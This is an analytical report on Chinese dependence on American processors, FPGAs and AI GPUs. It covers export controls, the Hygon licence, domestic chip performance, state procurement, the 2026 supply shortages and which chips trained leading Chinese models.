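Supercomputers were the earliest large test of Chinese dependence. China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, and in June 2013 it became the world's fastest supercomputer, at 33.9 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second). It contained 32,000 Intel Xeon CPUs and 48,000 Xeon Phis, Intel chips with many small cores that did most of the arithmetic. The university planned to use newer Intel chips to raise its theoretical peak to about 110 petaflops in 2015.

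In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship the chips. Intel applied and the department refused. In February 2015 BIS put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were used in "nuclear explosive activities".

The university then designed the Matrix-2000 to replace Intel's Xeon Phi. It could do about 2.5 trillion calculations per second, compared with about 1 trillion for the Intel chip. The upgraded machine appeared in the world rankings in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflops, with a theoretical peak of 100.7. China got most of the planned speed, roughly three years late. The machine still relied on American CPUs to run the operating system. Each of its 17,792 nodes had two Intel Xeons of the 2013 generation, along with two Matrix-2000s that did the heavy arithmetic.

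Another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and none from Intel. It took first place in June 2016 at 93 petaflops, almost three times the speed of the original Tianhe-2. Sunway had built a supercomputer on its own processors in 2011, so the American refusal can at most have sped up work that was well under way, although commentators often present TaihuLight as a result of the refusal.

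Both replacements had an advantage that a chip for office PCs wouldn't have. Supercomputer users run a fairly small number of scientific programs, have the source code and expect to adapt it to each new machine. So the Chinese engineers had to make a fast chip but could largely ignore decades of x86 software.

### AMD's licence to Hygon

In February 2016 AMD licensed its processor technology to a Chinese joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang, known as THATIC or Higon. According to Design & Reuse's *AMD Licenses x86 To China*, AMD stood to get $293 million in fees plus royalties, and Intel was likely to object because its own agreement with AMD didn't allow AMD to sub-license x86.

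The partners dealt with this by setting up two companies, as WikiChip explains:

1. AMD owned most of the first, Haiguang Microelectronics, which held the x86 technology and arranged production at an outside foundry. Since AMD controlled this company, AMD could argue that it had not passed the x86 licence to anyone else.
2. The Chinese partner owned most of the second, Haiguang IC Design. It licensed the technology from the first company, designed the chips and sold them under the name Hygon.

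Hygon's first CPU, in 2018, was so close to AMD's Zen design that programmers could reuse most of AMD's code to support it in Linux. Hygon replaced some of the encryption functions with Chinese ones.

BIS put Higon, both joint ventures and the supercomputer maker Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019. It stated in the Federal Register (2019) that Sugon's activities were contrary to American national security or foreign policy, and that Sugon owned most of Higon, which had stakes in the ventures. Any American export to them then needed a licence, with a presumption of denial and no exceptions, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019).

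The listing probably cut Hygon off from less new AMD technology than it might seem. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said a few weeks earlier that the deal covered a single generation and that AMD was not licensing later designs. AMD also said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments before entering the deal and that no agency had objected. If AMD's account is right, the government could have stopped the transfer three years earlier but acted only after Hygon had a complete, modern x86 design to build on.

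Hygon has since developed the design much further. *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company presented a server CPU with up to 128 cores and 512 threads, the separate streams of instructions that a chip can work on at once. That is four threads per core, while AMD's server cores handle two, so Hygon must have changed the core substantially.

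AMD still owns shares in both ventures, according to its annual filing for 2025, although it had already valued them at zero in 2021. It also kept earning money from the licence after the listing. Its filing for 2022 recorded a "licensing gain" of $102 million from a milestone payment and royalties. The licensing gain was $34 million in 2023, $48 million in 2024 and $67 million in 2025. If these later gains are still royalties from Hygon, AMD, which taught Hygon to make x86 chips, has earned more from the licence each year since 2023 as Hygon's sales have grown.

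### How good are the Chinese chips?

Chinese makers tend to compare their CPUs with older rivals, although comparisons with what Intel and AMD sell now would be the most useful. Loongson compares its four-core desktop chip, the 3A6000, with an Intel Core i3 from 2020. It says its 32-core server chip from 2025 matches Intel's Xeon Gold 6338 from 2021.

SPEC, an industry body that sets standard tests, publishes results for both the Xeon Gold 6338 and current chips. On its test of whole-number calculations, AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, released in 2024, does roughly seven times as much work as the Xeon. If Loongson's 32-core chip performs about as well as the Xeon, as the company claims, a data centre would need about seven of them to replace one of AMD's. Most of the difference comes from AMD's chip having six times as many cores.

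An independent test of desktop chips by the website Phoronix in early 2026 also found a wide gap. AMD's six-core Ryzen 5 9600X ran a set of Linux programs about three times as fast as Loongson's 12-core 3B6000. Clock speed accounts for much of the difference. Loongson's chips run at around 2.5 gigahertz and the Ryzen can exceed 5, so even a Loongson core that did the same work in each cycle would take twice as long.

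Hygon is closer, at least on paper. Its CPU has 128 cores, as many as Intel's Xeon 6980P, and Hygon reports that it does 15 percent more work per clock cycle than before. But AMD's latest server CPU, code-named Venice, has up to 256 cores and went into production in May 2026. Core counts are also a weak guide to performance, because they don't measure how fast each core runs or how much power it uses.

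A slower chip is good enough for many jobs. Loongson's 16-core server CPU, launched in June 2026, uses 40 watts and is intended for cheap file, database and web servers in small businesses, according to Uko (2026), in *China’s Loongson launches homegrown 16-core server CPU built on LoongArch architecture*. A clerk filling in forms would hardly notice the difference between a Loongson and a Ryzen, but a cloud company using the slower chip would have to buy, house and power more servers.

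### What the state buys

The Chinese government has created a market for domestic processors through a programme called Xinchuang, which favours them, along with domestic operating systems and other software, in government offices and state-owned companies.

The programme works partly through lists of approved products. In December 2023 a state testing centre, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors, all 18 of them Chinese. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that party and government bodies above township level had to include this standard in their purchasing requirements. The list includes x86 chips from Hygon and Zhaoxin as well as Arm and Loongson designs, so a foreign instruction set doesn't disqualify a processor that a Chinese company designed.

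State-owned companies have a separate deadline. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the industry ministry had told the largest telecom carriers to phase out foreign processors at the core of their networks by 2027. Officials asked the carriers to check their networks for foreign chips and draw up timetables. The ministry did not publish the order, so its exact scope is uncertain, but the carriers' purchases are consistent with the report. In a 2024 tender for about 156,000 servers, China Telecom set aside roughly two thirds for models with Chinese processors.

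According to Xie, Hygon and Huawei's Kunpeng have gained the most in the public sector because they perform better and have more software than the other Chinese CPUs. Guaranteed orders let them spread development costs over more chips without having to beat Intel and AMD on price or speed.

### What everyone else buys

Xie's two market shares, 61 percent among public bodies and 20 percent overall, give a rough estimate of how well Chinese CPUs sell without government help. If public bodies bought a quarter of all CPUs, the Chinese share among other buyers would be only about 6 percent. If they bought a tenth, it would be about 15 percent. The estimate is rough because the 61 percent covers only desktops, while the 20 percent also includes servers. But for any plausible size of the public sector, Intel and AMD dominate the open market.

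An official of the China Computer Industry Association, quoted in Securities Times, put 2024 sales of domestic CPUs much higher, at about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion). That would be well above Intel's and AMD's combined revenue from China, and Hygon, one of the two market leaders, had total sales of only about 9 billion yuan that year. The association must be counting much more than Chinese server and PC processors, perhaps phone chips or foreign CPUs sold in China.

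The Swiss bank UBS estimated that Intel had 54.9 percent of the worldwide server market in the first quarter of 2026, AMD 27.4 percent and Arm chips 17.7 percent. In 2019 Intel had more than 90 percent, according to RTÉ. Chinese buyers who have left Intel since then may therefore have switched to AMD, which is also American.

### Intel's and AMD's revenue from China

The companies' accounts suggest that some of them did. The figures below come from their annual filings and are in billions of dollars.

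| Year | Intel | AMD | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 14.9 | 3.4 | 18.3 |
| 2024 | 15.5 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| 2025 | 12.7 | 7.8 | 20.4 |

China provided 24 percent of Intel's revenue in 2025 and 22 percent of AMD's. Intel's sales in China fell by 18 percent that year while AMD's rose by 24 percent, and their combined sales there were higher than in 2023.

These totals are an imperfect measure of how many American CPUs Chinese firms use. Both companies assign revenue to the place where they bill the customer, so they count a processor billed to a factory in China as a Chinese sale even if it goes into a laptop for Germany. The totals also include other products. AMD's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 included about $390 million from AI chips, according to its results, and Intel's included FPGAs until Intel sold control of its subsidiary Altera in September that year.

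American policy had some effect on Intel. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let it sell laptop processors to Huawei. But Intel's filing for 2025 also gives commercial reasons for weaker sales across the company. PC makers used up chips they already had, partly because Intel had offered some of them incentives to buy early in 2024. Late in 2025 Intel's factories couldn't make enough wafers to meet demand. Intel had also cut server prices to compete.

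Those reasons can't easily account for the whole decline in China. Intel's revenue from PC processors fell by $1.1 billion worldwide, much less than the $2.8 billion fall in its revenue from China, and its total revenue hardly changed. Its revenue from the United States rose by almost exactly as much as its revenue from China fell. This may be a coincidence, but a large customer moving its billing from China to the United States would have had the same effect on the accounts.

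AMD's growth had commercial causes too. Demand for its server CPUs was strong, and AMD (2025) reported in an amended filing that it shipped 15 percent more PC processors in 2025 and raised their average price by 31 percent. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show how much of the increase in China came from higher prices.

### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 Chinese companies had trouble getting enough American CPUs because AI agents had increased demand for them, not because of export controls. AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps. Between calls to the AI model, they search for information and run other software, and most of that work runs on CPUs. Su estimated that data centres would go from one CPU for every four GPUs to equal numbers in 2026.

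Intel and AMD couldn't keep up with demand, and by February they were warning Chinese customers of long waits. By June, according to Securities Times, typical delivery times had risen from one or two weeks to between eight and twelve weeks. Some models took six months. Server CPU prices had risen by 10 to 15 percent since March. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud and internet companies were under pressure in July to sign long-term supply commitments. Companies would have had little reason to accept such terms if they had an equally good domestic alternative.

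The shortage has also brought Chinese makers customers that the government didn't send them. Loongson's chairman, Hu Weiwu, said in May that engineering teams in the Pearl River Delta had approached the company because foreign CPUs had become more expensive. He said Loongson would use the chance to win business instead of raising its prices. Hygon's first-quarter revenue rose more than 68 percent from a year earlier, though some of the growth may have come from its AI chips.

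## How far do Chinese firms depend on American FPGAs?

Chinese firms can buy small and medium-sized FPGAs from domestic makers, but they still depend on American companies for the largest ones. This matters most to chip designers, who use large FPGAs to test a processor's design before paying a foundry to make it. Chinese makers probably have between a tenth and a fifth of China's FPGA market by value.

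### How an FPGA works

The basic unit of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs has four entries. If the entries are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the customer loads 0, 1, 1 and 1 instead, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The tables in large FPGAs usually have six inputs and 64 entries.

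Each lookup table has a register beside it that holds one bit until the next clock tick. Programmable switches connect the tables and registers through a dense grid of wires, so engineers can build anything from a simple counter to a complete processor. Most FPGAs also contain ready-made multipliers and blocks of memory, because building these from lookup tables wastes space. High-speed transceivers exchange data with other chips.

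An FPGA's switches take up much of the silicon and slow down the signals. A fixed chip made with the same process is smaller and faster and uses less power, but designing it and preparing the factory cost money up front. Suppose that costs $20 million and each chip then costs $20, while an FPGA for the same job costs $500. The fixed chip saves $480 per unit, so it recovers the upfront cost only after about 42,000 units. A radar maker that builds 500 sets would therefore spend less by buying FPGAs.

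FPGAs also suit jobs that need an answer within a very short, predictable time. An FPGA can process data as it arrives and take the same number of clock cycles every time. A CPU has to copy the data to memory and work through a list of instructions, and other programs may interrupt it.

### Base stations, radar and data centres

In a mobile base station, an FPGA can filter radio signals and steer them towards individual phones. Phone companies start building a new generation of network while engineers are still revising the standard, and FPGAs let base-station manufacturers update the circuits afterwards. Manufacturers tend to switch to chips with fixed circuits once the standard is settled and sales are large enough. *Reprogramming the future* (Lee, Kidd and Schneier, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the Chinese company Pango is Huawei's largest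 supplier of FPGAs.

A modern radar can have hundreds of small antennas. Its processor delays each antenna's signal by a slightly different amount so that echoes from one direction add up, and an FPGA can do this for many antennas at once. Missiles also need a few specialised electronic units that react quickly. Lee and colleagues give the American Javelin anti-tank missile as an example.

Chinese weapons makers have domestic suppliers of FPGAs. 中华网's promotional article *硬核上新！中科亿海微国产先进制程FPGA＋端侧感控SoC齐发，完善国产芯片布局* (2026) reports that Ehiway demonstrated its products in radar and inertial navigation in July 2026. Another promotional article, 中华网's *FPGA供应链迎来新变局* (2026), says that defence and aerospace customers already use one Ehiway series in volume. These customers also seem to pay well. Fudan Microelectronics sells many FPGAs for "high-reliability" uses, a term that in China generally covers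 aerospace and defence. Its FPGA business had a gross margin of about 75 percent in 2025, while its rival Anlogic, which sells mainly to industry, had a margin of 40 percent.

In data centres, FPGAs mostly do supporting work. In a Chinese newspaper report, Guo Xilin, an applications director at Anlogic, said a server's circuit boards often need several small or medium-sized FPGAs to add connections and pass data along (蔡, 2026, *交付周期从8至12周拉长至约52周！海外FPGA大厂交付骤延，国产厂商加速切入AI推理市场*).

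Guo also argued that linked FPGAs with plenty of memory could run trained AI models more cheaply than GPUs, especially in government offices that can't send data to an outside cloud. This may be true for a small office, but such a system would be slow. Fudan's most powerful FPGA for AI performs 128 trillion operations per second, fewer than even the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. The memory usually attached to an FPGA is also much slower than the high-bandwidth memory in a GPU.

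### How to test a processor that does not exist yet

Chip designers want to find errors before manufacture because each attempt to make a chip at a foundry is expensive. Anlogic has budgeted 211 million yuan (about $30 million) for trial production of at least two series of large FPGAs.

Designers can simulate a new processor in software, but this is slow. If a simulator runs 1,000 of the processor's clock cycles per second, starting an operating system that needs 10 billion cycles would take almost four months. A rack of FPGAs running the same design at 10 million cycles per second would take 17 minutes.

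As the distributor Microchip USA's *AMD Unveils Revolutionary VP1902* explains, designers commonly spread the processor over a series of large FPGAs. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers take the code that describes the processor and replace the parts an FPGA can't copy directly, such as special memory blocks, with equivalents that it can.
2. Software translates the code into lookup tables and registers. If the processor is too big for one FPGA, the software divides it among several, looking for places to cut where few signals cross.
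3. The signals that do cross a cut have to share the connections between chips. If 20,000 signals cross and there are 1,000 connections, each connection carries 20 signals in turn. The whole design has to run more slowly so that all 20 can arrive within each clock cycle.
4. The software chooses a position for every table and a route for every wire, which can take many hours. Engineers load the resulting files onto the FPGAs.
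5. The rack now behaves like the finished processor, only more slowly. Programmers start an operating system on it and run real software.
6. When something goes wrong, engineers stop the clock and read out the registers to find the mistake. They correct the code, rebuild the files and try again. They send the design to the foundry only when the tests stop turning up serious errors.

AMD built its VP1902 for testing chips. EEJournal's *With 18.5 million logic cells, AMD’s Versal VP1902 Premium Adaptive SoC* says that for this work "bigger FPGAs are always better." According to AMD (2023), the VP1902 has 18.5 million logic cells, a common unit of FPGA size, and allows debugging up to eight times faster than its predecessor, the VU19P.

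Suppose a new processor needs 150 million logic cells. If engineers could fill every FPGA completely, they would need nine VP1902s, or 38 FPGAs with 4 million cells each. With 38 FPGAs, the software would have to split the design in many more places, so more signals would have to share connections and the test would run more slowly. There would also be 703 possible pairs of chips to connect instead of 36. A Chinese designer could still test the processor this way, but would wait longer for each result and have more hardware that could fail.

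American suppliers need a licence to send AMD's VP1902 to China. According to AMD's specifications, the chip's transceivers can together send about 6,000 gigabits per second, 12 times the export threshold. Much older chips can need a licence too. A reply in *FPGA ECCN Request*, a thread on Altera's support forum, put a chip from Altera's Stratix IV family, launched in 2008, under the same export-control entry for high-end FPGAs as the VP1902.

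### The largest Chinese and American FPGAs

| FPGA | Announced | Capacity as stated by the maker | Process node | Maker's design software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD VP1902 | 2023 | 18.5 million logic cells | 7 nm | Vivado |
| Altera Stratix 10 GX 10M | 2019 | about 10 million logic elements | 14 nm | Quartus |
| AMD VU19P | 2019 | about 9 million logic cells | 16 nm | Vivado |
| Fudan's largest | In its range by mid-2026 | 4 million "logic resources" | 10 to 19 nm | Its own |
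| Anlogic's planned series | In development | Not yet announced | FinFET (roughly 16 nm or below) | Its own |

The capacities are hard to compare because makers count differently. AMD counts each lookup table as about 2.2 logic cells, so it lists the VP1902's 8.46 million tables as 18.5 million cells. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics' *Results Announcement for the Half-Year Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists FPGAs with 50,000 to 4 million "logic resources". The VP1902 is 4.6 times as large as Fudan's biggest FPGA if Fudan counts the way AMD does, but 2.1 times as large if Fudan counts lookup tables. In the second case, Fudan has roughly matched the VU19P, seven years after AMD's subsidiary Xilinx announced it.

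Fudan may find it difficult to get its best designs made. In September 2025 BIS put it on the Entity List with Footnote 4, as DIGITIMES reported. A foundry that uses American technology, such as TSMC, therefore needs a licence to supply Fudan with almost any chip. Fudan's FPGA sales still rose by 9 percent in the first half of 2026, to 740 million yuan, but some of the chips it sold may have come from stocks it had built up to protect its supply. In June its inventories across all products were worth more than its total sales for the half-year.

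Anlogic is further behind. In its 2021 listing notice, it admitted a very large gap between itself and market leaders that were already producing 7-nanometre FPGAs (安路科技, 2021). In 2026 it was raising money for a three-year, 735-million-yuan (about $100 million) project to develop its own very large FPGAs. It warned in its prospectus, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (安路科技, 2026), that the project was at an early stage and might fail.

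The project's budget suggests why large FPGAs are hard to develop. According to 立信会计师事务所's *关于上海安路信息科技股份有限公司申请向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026), a letter from Anlogic's auditor to the stock exchange, the company plans to employ almost as many software developers as chip designers. Customers need software to turn their code into a file for their particular FPGA, and on a large FPGA that software has to place and connect millions of lookup tables. Anlogic also plans to spend 54 million yuan on licences for high-speed interface circuits, so it doesn't expect to develop all of them itself.

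AMD has had much longer than Fudan to develop its software, and it works with Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, the main suppliers of chip design tools. Fudan says it has its own tools for every step. Even if they work well, a customer has to learn them and convert existing projects.

### Suppliers and market shares

Four American companies, AMD, Altera, Lattice and Microchip, had 90 percent of the world FPGA market in 2022, according to a Chinese broker's report, *FPGA的国产替代现在是什么情况？* (李, 2023). AMD entered the business that year by buying Xilinx. The four companies still have most of the world market, according to Anlogic's 2026 prospectus.

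The main Chinese makers concentrate on different customers:

| Company | Main customers | Size or backing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anlogic | Industry, telecoms | Sales of 520 million yuan in 2025 |
| Fudan Microelectronics | Aerospace, satellites, telecoms | FPGA sales of 740 million yuan in the first half of 2026 |
| Pango | Telecoms, including Huawei | Investment from government-backed funds |
| Gowin | Cars, industry, connected devices | A state-backed fund became the largest shareholder in 2022 |

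Xilinx and Intel, which then owned Altera, had 70 percent of the Chinese FPGA market in 2019, according to MacroPolo's *Chip on the Shoulder* (2019). *安路科技* (蒋, 2021) quotes a count by the research firm Frost & Sullivan in which Xilinx, Altera and Lattice had 85 percent of FPGA shipments to China in 2019. These figures are too old to describe the market now.

The companies' sales give a rough estimate of the Chinese makers' share of China's FPGA market in 2025. Frost & Sullivan had forecast that the market would be 33.2 billion yuan that year. Anlogic's sales plus Fudan's FPGA sales, with Fudan's first-half figure doubled to estimate the full year, come to about 1.9 billion yuan, or 6 percent of the forecast. If Pango, Gowin and the smaller makers together sold the same amount, the Chinese share was about 11 percent. The forecast may be too high because it predates the slump in demand that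 began in 2023. If the market was a third smaller than forecast, the Chinese share would be about 17 percent.

### The shortage of 2026

FPGAs, like server CPUs, became scarce in 2026. Xilinx and Lattice announced price rises of 10 to 20 percent in March, according to 钛媒体's *国产FPGA，机会来了*. By August, 蔡 reports, delivery times for imported FPGAs had grown from 8–12 weeks to about a year. Buyers who couldn't wait paid far more. Dealers' price for one popular model had risen from about 120 yuan at the start of the year to 1,200, according to a Securities Times survey quoted by 中华网.

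Many customers can't easily switch, even at those prices. A replacement FPGA's pins have to match the circuit board, and its software has to reproduce the old circuit with the right timing. Ehiway offers chips that fit the same sockets as some models in Xilinx's Spartan-6 series, which dates from 2009, but it acknowledges in a promotional article that customers still have to convert the design and retest the whole product.

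The shortage has still helped Chinese makers. Anlogic expected sales of 410 to 450 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 84 to 101 percent more than a year earlier. It gave several reasons, including demand from factories, power companies and data centres. But 2025 had been a poor year. Even two such half-years would bring in less than the $155 million (about 1 billion yuan) Anlogic earned in 2022, so it has so far recovered lost sales more than it has entered new markets.

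### The blocked purchase of Lattice

In 2016 and 2017, Canyon Bridge, a California private equity firm backed by the Chinese government, tried to buy the American FPGA maker Lattice for $1.3 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, could not agree with the companies on safeguards (Lattice Semiconductor, 2017) and recommended against the deal. President Trump prohibited it on 13 September 2017.

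The president's order (White House, 2017) named a Chinese investment company as the parent of one of the fund's partners. In a separate statement, quoted in Global Trade Magazine's *Trump Blocks Deal Due to National Security Concerns*, the White House said it was concerned about the transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the security of the American chip supply and the US government's use of Lattice products.

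Buying Lattice would have given the Chinese investors working products, patents, design software and experienced engineers. It would have been less help to anyone who needed very large FPGAs, which Lattice didn't make. Since then, Chinese companies have made the most progress on the small and medium-sized chips that Lattice sells.

### Could Chinese makers undercut American ones?

Lee and colleagues argue that American companies could lose this part of the market to China. China is building many factories for older process nodes, which are good enough for most small and medium-sized FPGAs. The government has also funded companies that design FPGAs, partly through a national chip fund called the Big Fund. In June 2025 Lee and colleagues expected the new factories to start production within one to three years, after which subsidised Chinese FPGAs might be too cheap for American suppliers to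 match. The United States could then end up relying on Chinese chips in weapons and essential infrastructure, and China could cut off the supply or tamper with the chips.

Anlogic's plans partly support this. The company wants to spend 588 million yuan on more FPGAs made with older, flat transistors. In a letter, its auditor describes these FPGAs as a main area for replacing foreign chips and says Chinese companies already ship them in large numbers.

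But Anlogic's accounts suggest it would struggle to sustain a long price war. It lost 272 million yuan in 2025 and spent 66 percent of its revenue on research and development, a cost that a cheap factory does little to reduce. Lee and colleagues themselves note that the Big Fund cut its holding in Anlogic from about 39 million shares to 31 million as the chip market weakened. By the end of 2025, the fund held 23 million. The state may still be supporting Anlogic in other ways.

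So far, the market has also moved in the opposite direction to the one Lee and colleagues warned about. American suppliers raised their prices in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, although the warning covers the period until 2028. The warning also depends on Western customers being free to buy Chinese FPGAs and willing to redesign their products around them. Military customers care less about price than most, and the US government could forbid its suppliers to use Chinese chips.

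If prices do collapse, Lattice and Microchip have more to lose than AMD, because they depend more on small and medium-sized FPGAs. Cheap production on older nodes wouldn't be enough for Chinese chip designers to replace AMD's VP1902, because a substitute would need a more advanced foundry process, faster links and software that can manage a chip at least twice the size of Fudan's largest.

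## How far do Chinese AI developers depend on American GPUs?

Chinese AI developers trained most of their best-known models on Nvidia GPUs, but they increasingly run the finished models on Chinese chips. Foreign chips made up 63 percent of China's AI server market in 2024, according to *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) by TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei. TrendForce later put the foreign share at 34 percent for 2025 and forecast 21 percent for 2026, Deng reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026).

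The dependence is stronger in training because training needs more from a chip, and from the links and software around it.

### Training a model and running it

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion per token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

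Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For V4-Pro that comes to:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

An H200 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H200s would need about 28 days to do nearly 10 trillion trillion operations. The same number of H20s, also running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need about 190 days.

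Running the finished model takes only two operations per active weight, or 98 billion for each token. An H200 does this arithmetic in about 0.1 milliseconds, but it takes about 10 milliseconds to read the 49 billion active weights from memory, at one byte each. Memory speed therefore limits how fast it can answer a single user. An H20 takes about 12 milliseconds to read the weights, so it is only about a fifth slower than the H200 at answering one user, although it is almost seven times slower at training V4-Pro. V4-Pro is too big for one chip's memory, so several chips have to share the work, but that doesn't change the comparison much.

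Training also requires thousands of chips to work together on one job. A company running a trained model for users can split its chips into small groups, each with its own copy of the model. If one group fails, the others keep running.

### Links, reliability and CUDA

Chips exchange data constantly during training. When a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave V4-Pro additional training on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, this communication took 52.2 percent of the chips' working time before the team tuned its software, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

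Software can hide some of this delay. DeepSeek programmed its chips to exchange data for one group of experts while calculating with another. It estimates that, with this overlap, each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that ratio, an H200 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 320 gigabytes per second, well within what its links can carry. But the overlap only helps with traffic between experts, which accounted for 14.5 percent of communication time in the Shenzhen team's measurements. Most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing data between successive sections of the model.

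Reliability matters because a fault in one chip can stop the whole training run. Even Nvidia's chips fail often in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The cluster still did useful work more than 90 percent of the time because Meta's software could find the fault and restart training from a saved copy.

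CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's GPUs, dates from 2007. It includes a compiler, debugging tools and a large collection of kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a free programming library, and when their code multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a kernel that Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning. New kinds of model often need new kernels, and researchers usually write those for Nvidia GPUs first.

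### Chinese and American chips compared

The speeds in this table are theoretical peaks. Most come from the makers, but those for Baidu's and Hygon's chips come from the trade press and resellers. The 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 950s and the S5000 are assumed to be half the 8-bit speeds the makers advertise. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
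| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,250 | up to 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 4,000 | 288 | 22,000 | 3,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 128 | 3,200 | 784 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 128 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 144 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Moore Threads S5000 | about 500 | 80 | 1,600 | 784 |
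| Biren BR104 (2022) | 512 | 32 | 819 | 192 |
| Baidu Kunlun P800 | about 345 | — | — | — |
| MetaX C500 | about 240 | 64 | about 1,800 | — |
| Hygon K100-AI | about 192 | 64 | about 900 | — |
| Cambricon MLU370-X8 (2022) | 96 | 48 | 614 | 200 |
| Alibaba Zhenwu 810E | — | 96 | — | 700 |

Cambricon has published little about its newer chips, so its row understates what it can make now.

On paper, the Ascend 910C comes closest to the H200 in 16-bit computing power, with about 80 percent as much. Rubin, one of Nvidia's newest chips, has about five times the 910C's computing power and almost seven times its memory bandwidth.

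The Ascend 950PR is harder to rank. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* cites a Reuters report that it performs significantly better than the H20 but worse than the H200. A Chinese research firm put it between the H100 and the H200, according to TrendForce. Huawei's specifications support the firm's higher ranking only for memory capacity and for 4-bit calculations, which the older Nvidia chips lack special circuits for. The 950PR has more than three times the H20's computing power but less than half its memory bandwidth, so it should process a long prompt faster but generate an answer for a single user more slowly. The 950DT, which Huawei designed for training, has two and a half times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

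Buyers may also get less than the full specification. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis based on tests of a 950PR, reports that only a fraction of Huawei's chips and memory stacks meet the target. Huawei sorts both by quality and sells many versions, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory. Nvidia sorts only its processors by quality.

### Which chips trained the leading models?

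Developers don't always disclose their training hardware, and they have had less reason to since the controls tightened. These are some of the models with public statements about the hardware used to train them.

| Model | Released | Training hardware | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | Nvidia H800 | DeepSeek |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | Huawei Ascend | Huawei |
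| ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | Nvidia H800 | Baidu |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Nvidia H800 | Moonshot AI |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Huawei Ascend | Zhipu |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Huawei Ascend for part of the training | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Undisclosed | — |

Baidu designs its own AI chips but trained ERNIE 4.5 on Nvidia GPUs. The two models in the table trained wholly on Ascend chips show that these chips can complete a training run. They are limited evidence that Chinese developers can do without American GPUs, because Pangu is Huawei's own model, Huawei makes the Ascend chips, and GLM-Image is an image generator much smaller than V4-Pro.

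In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. It kept the Ascend chips for running the model.

Evidence on how far DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips to train V4 is mixed. Huawei said DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of the smaller V4-Flash model, but DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Reuters quoted an unnamed senior Trump administration official as saying that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it couldn't learn how the official knew.

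DeepSeek's technical report describes tests of its communication method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. But the company published only the CUDA version at the time, and it compared the output of new kernels bit for bit with that of hand-written CUDA kernels. Nvidia GPUs were therefore probably still its main development platform. This doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used for training, but it makes a run entirely on Ascend unlikely.

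The Shenzhen team's work is the best public evidence of how well Ascend chips can train a model of this size. With the standard software for V4-Pro, the team used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power. It raised this to 34.22 percent by dividing the work differently, moving some tasks to the CPUs and rewriting kernels. If the 910C's peak is 800 trillion operations per second, each chip's useful output rose from about 93 trillion operations per second to 274 trillion.

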